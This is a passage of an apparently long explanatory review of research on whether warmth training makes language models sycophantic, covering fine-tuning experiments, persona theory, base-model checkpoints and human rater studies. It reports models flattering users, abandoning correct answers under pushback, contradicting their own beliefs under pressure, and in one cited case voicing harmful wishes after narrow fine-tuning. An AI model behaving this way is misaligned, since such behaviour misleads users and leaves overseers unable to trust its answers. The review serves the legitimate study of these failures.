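The models sided with the user at least 93% of the time before and after any training. Even if warmth had made Llama agree with every user, its score would have fallen by only about 4 points. The warm and neutral versions differed by three to eight questions out of 900, and chance alone could produce a difference of about 16 questions, or nearly two points. The result is compatible with either no effect of warmth or a fairly large one.

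Neutral training seemed to make Qwen3 and DeepSeek more agreeable, by a little over 2 points each. That is slightly more than chance would usually produce, and it means DeepSeek disagreed with users half as often as before. This somewhat supports the artifact explanation, since nobody had asked for a warmer tone.

The test also measures something different from the sycophancy in the *Nature* study. Most of these questions have no agreed answer, so a model that sides with the user isn't affirming anything false. Ibrahim and colleagues added wrong answers to factual questions and found that the gap between warm and original models was wider when users stated a false belief. The neutral control doesn't test that finding, because Shi and colleagues never included a false factual belief of this kind in their prompts.

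### A warm prompt lowered accuracy without any fine-tuning

The same paper contains evidence that distribution shift cannot explain every loss. Before any fine-tuning, the team tried eight system prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini.

The prompts included a minimal one that asked for direct, accurate answers and the warm prompt from the earlier study. Switching from the minimal prompt to the warm one lowered Llama's accuracy from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA, from 55% to 43% on MedQA, and from 43% to 22% on Medical-o1, a set of medical reasoning problems. On GSM8K, however, Llama's accuracy rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a long, detailed prompt helped a weak model organize its work. GPT-4o-mini lost 7 points on GSM8K and 11 on TriviaQA, although TriviaQA's exact-match scoring can penalize correct but chatty answers.

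Warmth applied to every question can therefore do damage by itself, though the amount depends on the model and the task. This damage can also be avoided. Llama scored 80% on TruthfulQA, higher than with the minimal prompt, when its prompt allowed warmth but told it never to agree with incorrect claims.

None of the warm prompts made either model agree more with users' opinions. Llama's rate of disagreement rose from 3.7% under the minimal prompt to 5.0% under the earlier study's warm prompt and 6.9% under the most emotional one. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 6.9% to 7.6% and 9.0% under the same prompts. Rates this low have little room to fall, but that doesn't explain why they rose, so these small increases count somewhat against a link between warmth and opinion-matching. A prompt that put accuracy first raised Llama's rate much more, to 22.8%.

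### Training data closer to the tests

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 questions that resembled the benchmarks, many of them from the benchmarks' own training sets. GPT-4o answered each question once with the warm prompt and once in whichever tone suited the source. The warm models lost an average of 0.6 points on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, about a tenth of the loss after training on ShareGPT. The researchers conclude that the earlier losses came mainly from the mismatch between the training data and the tests.

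That may be right, but the second experiment changed other things as well. The smaller dataset meant about 150 updates per model instead of 500, which would reduce the damage even if the data matched no better. The warm training also had a much weaker effect on warmth, so the results are weak evidence about whether warmth itself does damage. CounselBench scores rose by only 0.14 in Llama and 0.09 in DeepSeek, and fell by 0.39 in Qwen3, whereas warm training on ShareGPT had raised Llama and DeepSeek by 0.8 and 0.9. The team's own empathy evaluators usually ranked the warm-trained models highest, though often by small margins.

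One harmful effect did remain, a drop in belief honesty on the MASK benchmark, which also supplied the disinformation questions in the *Nature* study. MASK establishes what a model believes and then tests whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure, for example when a user demands a persuasive article about how NASA faked the Moon landings. After warm training, honesty fell from 50% to 27% in Llama, from 31% to 22% in Qwen3 and from 68% to 55% in DeepSeek. With only 125 questions, the drop in Qwen3 could be due to chance, but the drop in Llama is far too large for that.

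This experiment had no neutral version, so some of the fall may come from the data and not the tone. In the ShareGPT experiment, which did have one, the warm models were more honest than the neutral ones in all three cases, by 2 to 15 points. But the adaptive models were more honest than the warm ones in both experiments and in every model, by 3 to 29 points. Both sets of responses in that comparison were rewritten or newly generated, so the old ChatGPT text can't explain the difference. The difference suggests that using a warm tone for everything makes a model less honest under pressure than choosing the tone to fit the request.

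Even so, the adaptive responses probably differ from the warm ones in more than tone. This matters most for sycophancy. Adaptive training on the second dataset raised the rate of disagreement with users from 3.7% to 9.6% in Llama, from 6.4% to 7.9% in Qwen3, and from 4.3% to 5.6% in DeepSeek. About 15% of that dataset, 703 questions, came from collections made to diagnose or reduce sycophancy, and GPT-4o answered all of these firmly in the adaptive version. A firm answer to a mistaken user is likely to contain a clearer correction, so the models were learning to disagree as well as to use a certain tone.

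The warm models were trained on the same 703 questions, but with warm answers. Their rate stayed at 3.7% in Llama and 6.4% in Qwen3, and rose to 5.6% in DeepSeek, matching the adaptive version. So warm training on this data did not make any of the models more sycophantic on this test. In DeepSeek, the improvement that seemed to come from the firm tone may have come entirely from the questions.

### Emotional messages did not make the warm models more sycophantic

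The *Nature* study found its largest sycophancy effects when users were emotional. To test how emotion affects accuracy, Shi and colleagues built a benchmark, EMOFACT. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their benchmarks and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after the question, making 13,312 emotional versions. They tested the original Llama and DeepSeek models and the warm and adaptive versions from the second experiment.

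The warm models did not agree more with emotional users. The warm Llama model disagreed with 8.6% of them, compared with 5.5% when the same questions came without emotion, and the warm DeepSeek model's rate hardly changed. These are again opinion questions, with disagreement rates so close to zero that they had little room to fall. On TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, emotional sentences lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 points in the original models and 1.8 points in the warm ones. Emotion without a false belief also widened the gap between original and warm models in the *Nature* study, but the one-point difference here could easily be noise.

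Honesty on MASK rose by 5 to 24 points in every model when the message was emotional. The team suggests that emotion makes models more careful. But a model that has just read a desperate plea may respond to it instead of writing the false article, and so say nothing that contradicts its beliefs. This could explain why the original Llama became 24 points more honest when the emotional sentence came last, but not when it came first. On the medical problems, the original Llama similarly sometimes sent emotional users to crisis services without answering the question. Its accuracy there fell from 43% to 29%, while the warm Llama's fell only from 53% to 49%.

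### One run with a reward for empathy

The team also used reinforcement learning to reward empathy directly in a single model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrote eight responses to each training prompt, drawn from a pool of 3,000. A second language model graded the responses for empathy, and training pushed Qwen towards the higher-scoring ones. The reward also included a smaller term for general quality, including accuracy, but the grader had no reference answers to check against.

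The model's empathy score on CounselBench rose from 3.59 to 3.92. TriviaQA accuracy and MASK honesty each fell by about 6 points, while TruthfulQA stayed at 77% and MedQA rose by 2 points. The rate of disagreement with users went from 3.6% to 3.1%, a change of four or five questions. Distribution shift could explain the losses here too, since the team trained the model only on emotional conversations and ran no control with a different reward. This single run gives only weak evidence that empathy lowers accuracy and honesty, and almost no evidence that it is linked to sycophancy.

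### The warmth score depends on the length of the text

Shi and colleagues also question SocioT Warmth, the automatic score that Ibrahim and colleagues used. Human raters scored the empathy of different responses to the same question, and the team checked how often each automatic measure matched the raters on which of two responses was more empathetic. SocioT matched the human ratings in 31% of pairs. The other six measures (GPT-4o, Gemini and four models that the team trained for the purpose) matched them in 70% to 80%.

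Length explains most of this failure. When the two responses were about equally long, SocioT matched people's judgments 51% of the time, slightly below the other measures' 55% to 61%. When an empathetic response was compared with a short neutral one, SocioT matched them only 12% of the time. In hand-written examples, the reply "OK." scored higher (0.153) than a long message of sympathy with an offer to listen (0.091).

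This bias may have exaggerated the rise in warmth in the *Nature* study, because the warm models wrote shorter responses than the originals. It doesn't undermine the error rates, which the team measured separately, and human raters also found the warm models warmer. Some disagreement with empathy ratings is also expected, because empathy and warmth are not quite the same. The problem is more serious for the coupling ratio, which divides by the change in warmth. If the warmth score partly reflects length, the ratio can't fairly compare models or training methods whose responses differ in length.

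### No direct replication so far

Ibrahim and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026. No one seems to have repeated the neutral control with larger models, or with users who state false factual beliefs.

Both teams' main experiments ended with supervised fine-tuning, but a related study also covers later training. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied responses that offer comfort in place of the practical help a user asked for. This is a different fault from sycophancy. In one test condition, 35% of responses were sycophantic but only 7.5% left out the help. They followed one family of open models, OLMo 2, through its training and gave it questions from distressed users who also faced a hard practical constraint. Comfort replaced the help in 52.3% of responses after supervised fine-tuning and in 13.8% after preference training.

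A failing linked to warmth that is common after supervised fine-tuning can therefore become much rarer later in training. But preference training doesn't always help. Blank and colleagues found that it nearly tripled the rate at which the newer OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers.

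## Is the link already present in human writing?

Warmth and agreement are probably linked to some extent in human writing, but the evidence is indirect. The argument has three steps: people who write warmly tend to avoid contradicting others, language models learn this pattern from their writing, and training a model to sound warm then selects a kind of character who also accommodates. Experiments give some support to the last two steps. The first rests mainly on research into how people treat each other in conversation, which doesn't measure what warm writers do in the text that models learn from.

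### How warm training could lead to agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues conjecture that warm wording and accommodating behaviour occur together in human text. People tell white lies and soften truths partly out of politeness, because a flat contradiction can make the other person feel less respected.

A model could learn to associate warmth with agreement because the association helps it predict text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Once a model has inferred what sort of person is writing, the rest of their text is easier to predict. If warm writers seldom contradict people, agreement is more likely to follow a friendly passage.

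The last step relies on an idea that researchers at the AI company Anthropic call the persona selection model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a base model can simulate many characters, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. For any training example, they ask what sort of character would give this reply to this message, and they predict that training on it will make the Assistant more like that character. The idea resembles Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis:

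P(character | replies) ∝ P(replies | character) × P(character).

Suppose that half of the characters a model can simulate are warm, and that 60% of the warm characters and 30% of the cold ones avoid contradicting people. Before any warmth training, 45% of all the characters avoid contradicting people. Training the model on warm replies to users who have made no mistakes would rule out the cold characters without favoring any of the warm ones over the others. The share that avoids contradicting people would then rise to 60%, making the model more sycophantic even though none of the training examples were sycophantic.

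Adding one reply that kindly corrects a user then lowers the accommodating share to 27%, if an accommodating character would write that reply with a probability of 0.2 and a candid one with a probability of 0.8.

These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the example illustrates how the human pattern works as a default on this account. The default matters most when the training examples don't settle whether a warm speaker is also sycophantic. A warm dataset with plenty of friendly corrections should therefore produce much less sycophancy than one without them.

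### Signs of the pattern in text

To test for the link directly, researchers would rate how warm each speaker is in a large sample of human conversations and count how often that speaker corrects a false statement. Some existing studies measure something related.

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) cites Douglas Biber's study of variation between speech and writing for the finding that objective language tends to be less warm and conversational. This is a clue that the link may already be present in human writing, but objective language is only loosely related to contradiction, since a textbook can be impersonal without correcting anyone and friends can argue.

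Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, scored the training data of three open models for sycophancy. They gave each model questions in which a user describes their background and opinions, and recorded its internal activations when the answer agreed with the user and when it disagreed. The average difference between the two gave them a "sycophancy direction". They then measured how far the model's activations pointed in that direction as it processed samples of its own training data, and set the average across all samples to zero.

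Pretraining text had the lowest scores in all three models, from −0.03 to −0.08. The SFT data scored from +0.01 to +0.05 and included the four highest-scoring datasets in each model. The highest-scoring datasets tended to be subjective, with words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual.

Cheerful text activates the same direction as agreement with a user's opinions. That fits the argument that the link is already present in human writing, but the direction may capture a pleasant tone as well as agreement, which would make the result partly circular. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from other AI models. A collection of preferences over human-written Reddit answers scored lower than both the fine-tuning data and the preference data in every model. If human writing were the main source of the pattern, the human answers would probably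 score higher.

Another result suggests that base models learn only a loose connection between the two traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had checkpoints (saved stages of training) of the open model OLMo 3 write about a sycophantic character. The character often accepted a doubtful premise, but the text rarely included emotional validation. The instructions may have caused some of this, as the team acknowledges. Still, if warmth and agreement were closely linked in human writing, a base model's sycophantic characters should be more comforting.

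The same study found that a sycophancy direction had formed within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining, and that adding it to the finished assistant's activations still made the assistant more sycophantic. A model therefore learns to represent sycophancy very early, but that doesn't mean it will be sycophantic by default, since it also learns to represent evil and rudeness early.

### Do base models already agree with users?

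Early tests gave conflicting results on whether models are sycophantic before instruction tuning or training on human feedback. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. The same year, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's base PaLM models with at least 62 billion parameters, and instruction tuning increased it.

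Yao and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lines of open models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. One test put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. Every base model shifted towards the claimed answer, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who usually gets these things wrong. Across ten such comparisons between sources and wordings, five pairs of base and released models, and four sets of questions, the base and released models ranked the two claims in the same order in 196 of 200 cases.

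This kind of deference looks more like weighing evidence than like kindness. But the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so some of the deference isn't weighing evidence either.

In the other test, the model answered first and the user then objected: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that the team could test usually abandoned no more than 20% of their correct answers. Every assistant-trained checkpoint gave way more often than its base model. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly. Giving way to a displeased user who offers no new reason is much closer to the conflict avoidance in the human-text argument, and it mostly appeared after pretraining. This is evidence against the simplest version of that argument, in which a model absorbs conflict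 avoidance from human text and carries it into every conversation.

Yang and colleagues also followed three open models through training, using three tests. The table gives the lowest and highest sycophancy rates among the three models at each stage.

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pushback | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% | 43–68% |
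| Agrees with the user's opinion (50% is neutral) | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% | 92–94% |
| Social sycophancy in personal advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% | 74–87% |

The first row seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, but the study in that row used a different kind of pushback. The user's rebuttals escalated from a simple objection to claims of authority, justifications and citations, so a model could change its answer because the argument was persuasive. Base models also produced more garbled replies, which makes their scores less reliable.

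The second row shows a clear tendency to agree before any assistant training. Some of this may not be sycophancy. A base model continues text and has no fixed role as an assistant, so after reading a person's biography and opinions it may be predicting how that person would answer the question. The last row uses the broad definition of sycophancy, which counts emotional validation, so part of the sharp rise during fine-tuning may be a rise in warmth.

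The team concludes that preference training isn't the main cause of sycophancy, because the rates after SFT were already at least 92% of those after preference training. On the first test, preference training raised OLMo 3's rate by only 3.3 points. But Blank and colleagues found that it more than doubled the rate at which OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers. Both teams studied 7-billion-parameter versions, so which stage seems responsible depends heavily on how researchers pressure the model.

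### Base models no longer learn only from human writing

Even a sycophantic base model may not have learned sycophancy from ordinary human text. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), the largest study of this kind, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, had the user state the opposite opinion, and measured how much more often the model changed its verdict than after a neutral remark.

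Most model lines deferred to users before assistant training began. The starting point depended on the training data. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion was 24 points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. It jumped to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of the next stage, for which the developers had added instruction data. In Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, the effect stayed low throughout pretraining and rose only with supervised fine-tuning, from 10 to 27 points. K2-Horizon deferred to users from its first available checkpoint. Across the model lines, later training raised or lowered the effect by a median of 11 points.

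The jump in OLMo 3 matters to the dispute because developers now mix examples of instructions and answers into pretraining, so a "base" model may already have learned something about how assistants behave. Huang and Cai can't isolate the cause, because other things changed at the same time, but the timing fits the artifact explanation better than a steady inheritance from human prose. The older findings by Perez and Wei are less affected by this problem, since the models they tested predate the spread of chatbot-written text.

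Huang and Cai also examined which questions models yielded on under pressure. After accounting for verdicts that a model changed even without pressure, they found that the base model's pattern barely predicted the released model's in most model lines. Models that shared a base but had different assistant training yielded on different questions. Pretraining may make models generally inclined to yield, but which questions they yield on depends largely on later training.

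None of these studies made a base model warmer and measured how its agreement changed. They show where sycophancy comes from, but it could come from pretraining without being connected to warmth.

### People expect different things from AI and from each other

Models might also carry over human norms about when to comfort someone. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues prompted assistants to describe what a user wanted. For questions about personal conflicts and advice, the most common two-word phrase in these descriptions was "seeking validation".

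Cheng and colleagues then asked people what kind of support they would expect for the same questions. For messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance, people chose emotional support or reassurance 94% of the time when the question was addressed to another person, but 58% when it was addressed to an AI. For posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the figures were 68% and 54%. They conclude that models reproduce the norms of conversation between people and fail to adjust for what users want from an AI.

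The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the two groups answered different questions. One group imagined asking an AI and said what they would expect, while the other judged what somebody else was seeking. A further comparison with more closely matched wording also found that people expected more information and practical help from AI. But every model in the study had already gone through assistant training, so the study can't show that pretraining taught them to expect people to want validation. Changing these assumptions inside the models changed emotional validation a lot, but affected factual sycophancy only weakly and unevenly.

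### Does fine-tuning select a character?

Evidence for persona selection comes mainly from cases where narrow training changes a model broadly. For example, training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. The broad change disappears if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, because doing as asked reveals little about a person's character.

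*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides a different kind of support. It fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant. The stories gave no direct evidence of what the Assistant was like, so the models must have connected the Assistant with human characters in some way.

If warm fine-tuning works like this, changing what the examples imply about character should change the result. For example, if every user in the training data asked for a warm tone, the warm replies would be weaker evidence of an accommodating personality, and the fine-tuning should cause less sycophancy. The warm system prompt in the *Nature* study also fits the theory, since it told the model to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend, which more or less describes a character.

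Other results fit less well. For example, the warm models did not lose significantly more accuracy when users expressed closeness. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory can explain. A model could learn to validate users' feelings and generalise this to their beliefs without simulating any particular sort of person.

### Agreeable characters usually agree more

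The most direct experiment on character had models play people of different temperaments. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 short character descriptions and gave them to 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Each model rated every character on a 40-item personality questionnaire that measures agreeableness, the tendency to be kind, trusting and cooperative. It then played the character and responded to 4,950 opinions, most ending with a question like "Don't you agree?"

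In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The correlation was as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model in the study. The table shows five of the models, with the characters split into a less agreeable and a more agreeable half. (Partial agreement counts as half.)

| Model | Correlation | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half | Default assistant |
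|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 36% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 3.2% | 9.0% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 24.6% | 32.8% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 61.6% | 56.7% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 41.0% | 39.5% | 39% |

Llama's correlation of 0.87 corresponds to a gap of only about 8 points between the two halves. A small difference can produce a high correlation here because each character's score is an average over thousands of opinions, which removes most of the noise. Across the nine models with a positive result, the gap ranged from 2.4 to 8.2 points.

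The correlation was also negative in Yi 6B (−0.29), and all three negative results were statistically significant. These results are a problem for the strongest intrinsic explanation. All 13 models learned from human text, so if that text made agreement inseparable from agreeableness, the correlation should not be negative in any of them. In its main tests, the team checked only for a positive link, so it recorded these three models as failing to show one.

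GPT-OSS's agreement scores barely changed from one character to another, so its two halves differed by only 1.5 points. That is too little to show that kind characters are more honest. The model rated some characters as far more agreeable than others, so it apparently could identify the trait, but the trait had little effect on its agreement. Its size or OpenAI's training could be responsible, but we can't tell which because the study included no other model above 8 billion parameters.

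### Most characters agreed less than the default assistant

In all nine models with a positive correlation, playing a character lowered agreement on average. For Llama, the fitted line predicts about 24% agreement even for a character with the highest possible agreeableness, compared with 36% for the default assistant. So the default assistant probably doesn't owe its higher agreement to an unusually agreeable character. Assistant training may add a tendency to go along with users, which taking on any definite personality, even a kind one, partly reduces.

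The characters' own opinions could also explain the drop. The characters include a private equity partner who strips the assets of failing firms and a pharmaceutical executive who defends high drug prices. People with such views will reject many of a user's opinions, while a default assistant has less reason to disagree.

The same problem affects the main result. The more agreeable characters include a monk who prays for the suffering and a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse, and they differ from the financiers in values as well as manners. If the users' opinions appealed more to compassionate people, the agreeable characters would agree more often because they shared those opinions. A fair test would present each opinion along with its opposite, since a sycophant would agree with both, but the paper doesn't describe doing this.

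The scoring is also simple. The researchers told models to begin with a fixed label, such as "AGREE because" or "PARTIALLY DISAGREE because", and a program read the label. If the label was missing, the program searched the reply for keywords and excluded the reply if it found none. This should work well when models follow the format, but a keyword search can easily mistake a phrase like "I can't agree" for agreement. The paper refers to an appendix for a check against human scoring, but the appendix contains only the scoring rules. Because the opinions are debatable, agreeing with one isn't necessarily an error, so the experiment doesn't measure sycophancy in the narrow sense.

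### Compassion and politeness are different things

Agreeableness may combine two traits that need not go together. Personality psychologists often divide it into compassion (concern for others' feelings and welfare) and politeness (respect for others and restraint from confronting them). Compassion is closer to warmth in the sense used here, while politeness is more likely to stop someone from saying "you're wrong". A compassionate person may even be more willing to correct a friend who could be hurt by a false belief.

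Shah and colleagues measured four parts of agreeableness: trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. Altruism and sympathy resemble compassion. Cooperation, which they define as a preference for avoiding conflict, is closer to politeness. It is also nearly the same as the sycophancy they were trying to predict, because a character who hates conflict will tend to say yes. Since they combined all four parts into a single score, the correlation could come entirely from conflict avoidance rather than warmth.

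This also weakens the first step of the human-text argument. White lies and tactful silence are evidence about politeness, so they support a link with warmth only to the extent that warm people are also polite. Many warm people are polite, but some are not.

Skilled therapists are among the exceptions. They show a client that they care while questioning the client's harmful beliefs, and good teachers do much the same with a student's mistakes. Such people appear in human text, so a model can learn something from them. But they may be underrepresented, since most therapy is private, while greetings, condolences and compliments are common online. If so, a model that learns only to be "warm" would more often be accommodating than candid, and its developer would have to supply examples of people who are warm but candid.

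Shah and colleagues could test part of this with the data they already have, which include each character's answers to ten questions on sympathy and ten on cooperation. If, among characters who don't mind conflict, the sympathetic ones agree with users no more often than the unsympathetic ones, then the models have learned to associate agreement with avoiding conflict much more than with compassion.

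## Do human raters reward warmth and agreement together?

People reward both warmth and agreement, but there is little evidence that they give extra credit for the combination. They rate a chatbot more highly when it takes their side, even in a neutral tone, and they like a moderate amount of friendliness. In two experiments that varied friendliness and agreement separately, neither made people value the other more, and on some measures each made people value the other less. Raters can still increase sycophancy by rewarding warmth alone if a model's friendly replies already agree with users more often than its unfriendly ones do.

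### People rate a chatbot higher when it takes their side

Researchers have suspected human raters since at least 2023, when Sharma and colleagues studied what makes one response win over another in human preference data. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), they found that a response was more likely to win if it matched the user's beliefs, even after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the classic form of preference training.)

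*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*) reports three more recent experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a post on the Reddit forum mentioned earlier, whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or found fault with them. In the other experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

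The table shows how much higher participants rated the sycophantic replies, on scales of about seven points.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, neutral tone (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
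| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

These effects are moderate but consistent. The middle column matters most here because all the replies in that experiment had the same neutral style, so people like a reply that takes their side even when it isn't especially friendly. However, having someone take your side may feel warm in itself.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much people want sycophancy. For the live chats, the team told GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from a dislike of being condemned. A milder alternative might have done better, but the team didn't include a neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as support. The experiments also dealt with who was right in a personal conflict, not with false factual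 beliefs.

Participants had trouble recognizing the sycophancy. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. After talking with the sycophantic chatbot, people were also more convinced they were right and less willing to apologize. A rating at the end of such a conversation would reward the model for misleading them.

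### Friendliness and agreement do not reinforce each other

The experiment that varied tone can show whether people value friendliness and agreement together. According to the preprint, the researchers started with replies in which GPT-4o had sided with the writer. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to reach the opposite verdict, using the arguments from the human answer, and then rewrite both versions in the tone of a close friend without changing the content.

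In the published analysis, the friendly tone had no significant effect on perceived quality, trust in the chatbot's ability or willingness to use it again. It mattered only for moral trust, which is the belief that the chatbot is honest, considerate and well-meaning. The preprint's estimates imply the following differences in moral trust from a neutral reply that finds fault with the user. (This assumes that the regression uses that reply as its baseline, which fits the percentages that the team reports.)

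| | Finds fault with the user | Takes the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly tone** | +0.41 | +0.39 |
| **Neutral tone** | 0 | +0.61 |

When the chatbot was friendly, participants trusted its integrity about as much whether it criticized or supported them. If participants valued warmth and agreement more when they came together, friendly support should have scored well above the other three combinations of tone and agreement. The estimates are imprecise, though. The published article also gives a slightly different figure for the interaction between tone and agreement, −0.57 instead of −0.63, with a confidence interval that almost reaches zero.

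Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar pattern with a different task. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and it either adapted to the participant's opinion or kept giving both sides. Participants rated how authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7.

| | Gives both sides | Adapts to the user's opinion |
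|---|---|---|
| **Complimentary tone** | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| **Neutral tone** | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Adapting to the user's opinion made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and the complimentary one less authentic. The analysis links these differences to trust, which suggests that praise and agreement together can look like an attempt to please. But praise also raised participants' sense of human contact from 3.56 to 4.10, and people who felt more of it trusted the chatbot more.

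The study was not a clean test of warmth, because the two tones barely differed. Participants rated how warm, friendly and complimentary the chatbot was at 4.97 in the complimentary condition and 4.81 in the neutral one. The complimentary chatbot's instructions also suggested phrases like "You're absolutely right!", which express agreement as well as praise. Such phrases could have made the chatbot sound inconsistent when it then gave both sides, yet participants still found that version more authentic than the one that adapted.

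### Onlookers see agreement as empathetic but don't prefer it

People seem to judge agreement differently when the chatbot is agreeing with someone else. In two of the studies in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (291 and 295 participants), people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Participants rated the chatbot on three aspects of sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement about the conversation. They also rated its empathy and other qualities. The table gives the correlations in both studies.

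| Rating of the chatbot | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Trust | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Intention to use it | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| Quality of information | −0.08, 0.00 | −0.27, −0.33 | 0.26, 0.26 |

Overall sycophancy also rose with perceived empathy, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.24. People who saw a chatbot as agreeing uncritically tended to see it as more empathetic, so warmth and agreement are partly linked in human judgment. The link is modest, since a correlation of 0.34 means one rating accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. It may not be causal, because a chatbot instructed to flatter differs in many ways from one that challenges the user.

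Onlookers did not trust an agreeable chatbot more or want to use it more, and they disliked an obsequious one. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may be harder to notice when it is directed at you. If so, it matters a great deal who does the rating. A paid rater judging a stranger's conversation is an onlooker, much like these participants, while someone who presses a thumbs-up button in their own chat is the person being flattered.

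Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt and prefer the response that repeats it. They have not tested this, but developers could do so fairly easily by having prompt writers and other people rate the same responses.

Agreement can also reduce trust when it leads to factual errors. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 participants, people who used a model that affirmed false beliefs relied on it only 58% of the time and said they trusted it less after the task, while trust rose in the other group. People may catch a factual mistake more easily than a one-sided view of a quarrel, so how much they like agreement probably depends on how easily they can check it.

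### People like some warmth, but not as much as possible

A developer who follows ratings closely may have little reason to make a model extremely warm. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia et al., 2026), 58 people, mostly students, talked to versions of Gemini 2.0 with minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, and rated each version on seven-point scales. The table shows the gains over the minimal level.

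| Change from the minimal level | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium warmth | +0.54 | +0.67 |
| Maximal warmth | +0.60 | +0.53 |
| Medium competence | +1.97 | +2.56 |
| Maximal competence | +2.31 | +3.02 |

Competence mattered several times as much as warmth, and the benefit of warmth levelled off at the medium setting. The rating of how human the chatbot seemed was the only one that depended on warmth but not significantly on competence. The study did not vary agreement, and its least competent chatbot may have been much worse than anything a developer would release. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that raters will always push a model to be warmer.

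*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that users enjoyed sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, while the one-sided presentation of facts made their attitudes more extreme. A chatbot might therefore present both sides and keep much of its appeal if it validates the person rather than their claims.

### How training turns a preference into behaviour

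Whether raters reward warmth, agreement or both, their preferences change a model through the same process. Besides rewarding replies that score well, preference training usually penalizes a model for moving too far from where it started. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving a reply y, and let r(y) be the reward for that reply. In the ideal case, the trained model's probabilities are

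π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A smaller β means a stronger push towards high rewards, so the strength of the training is k = 1/β.

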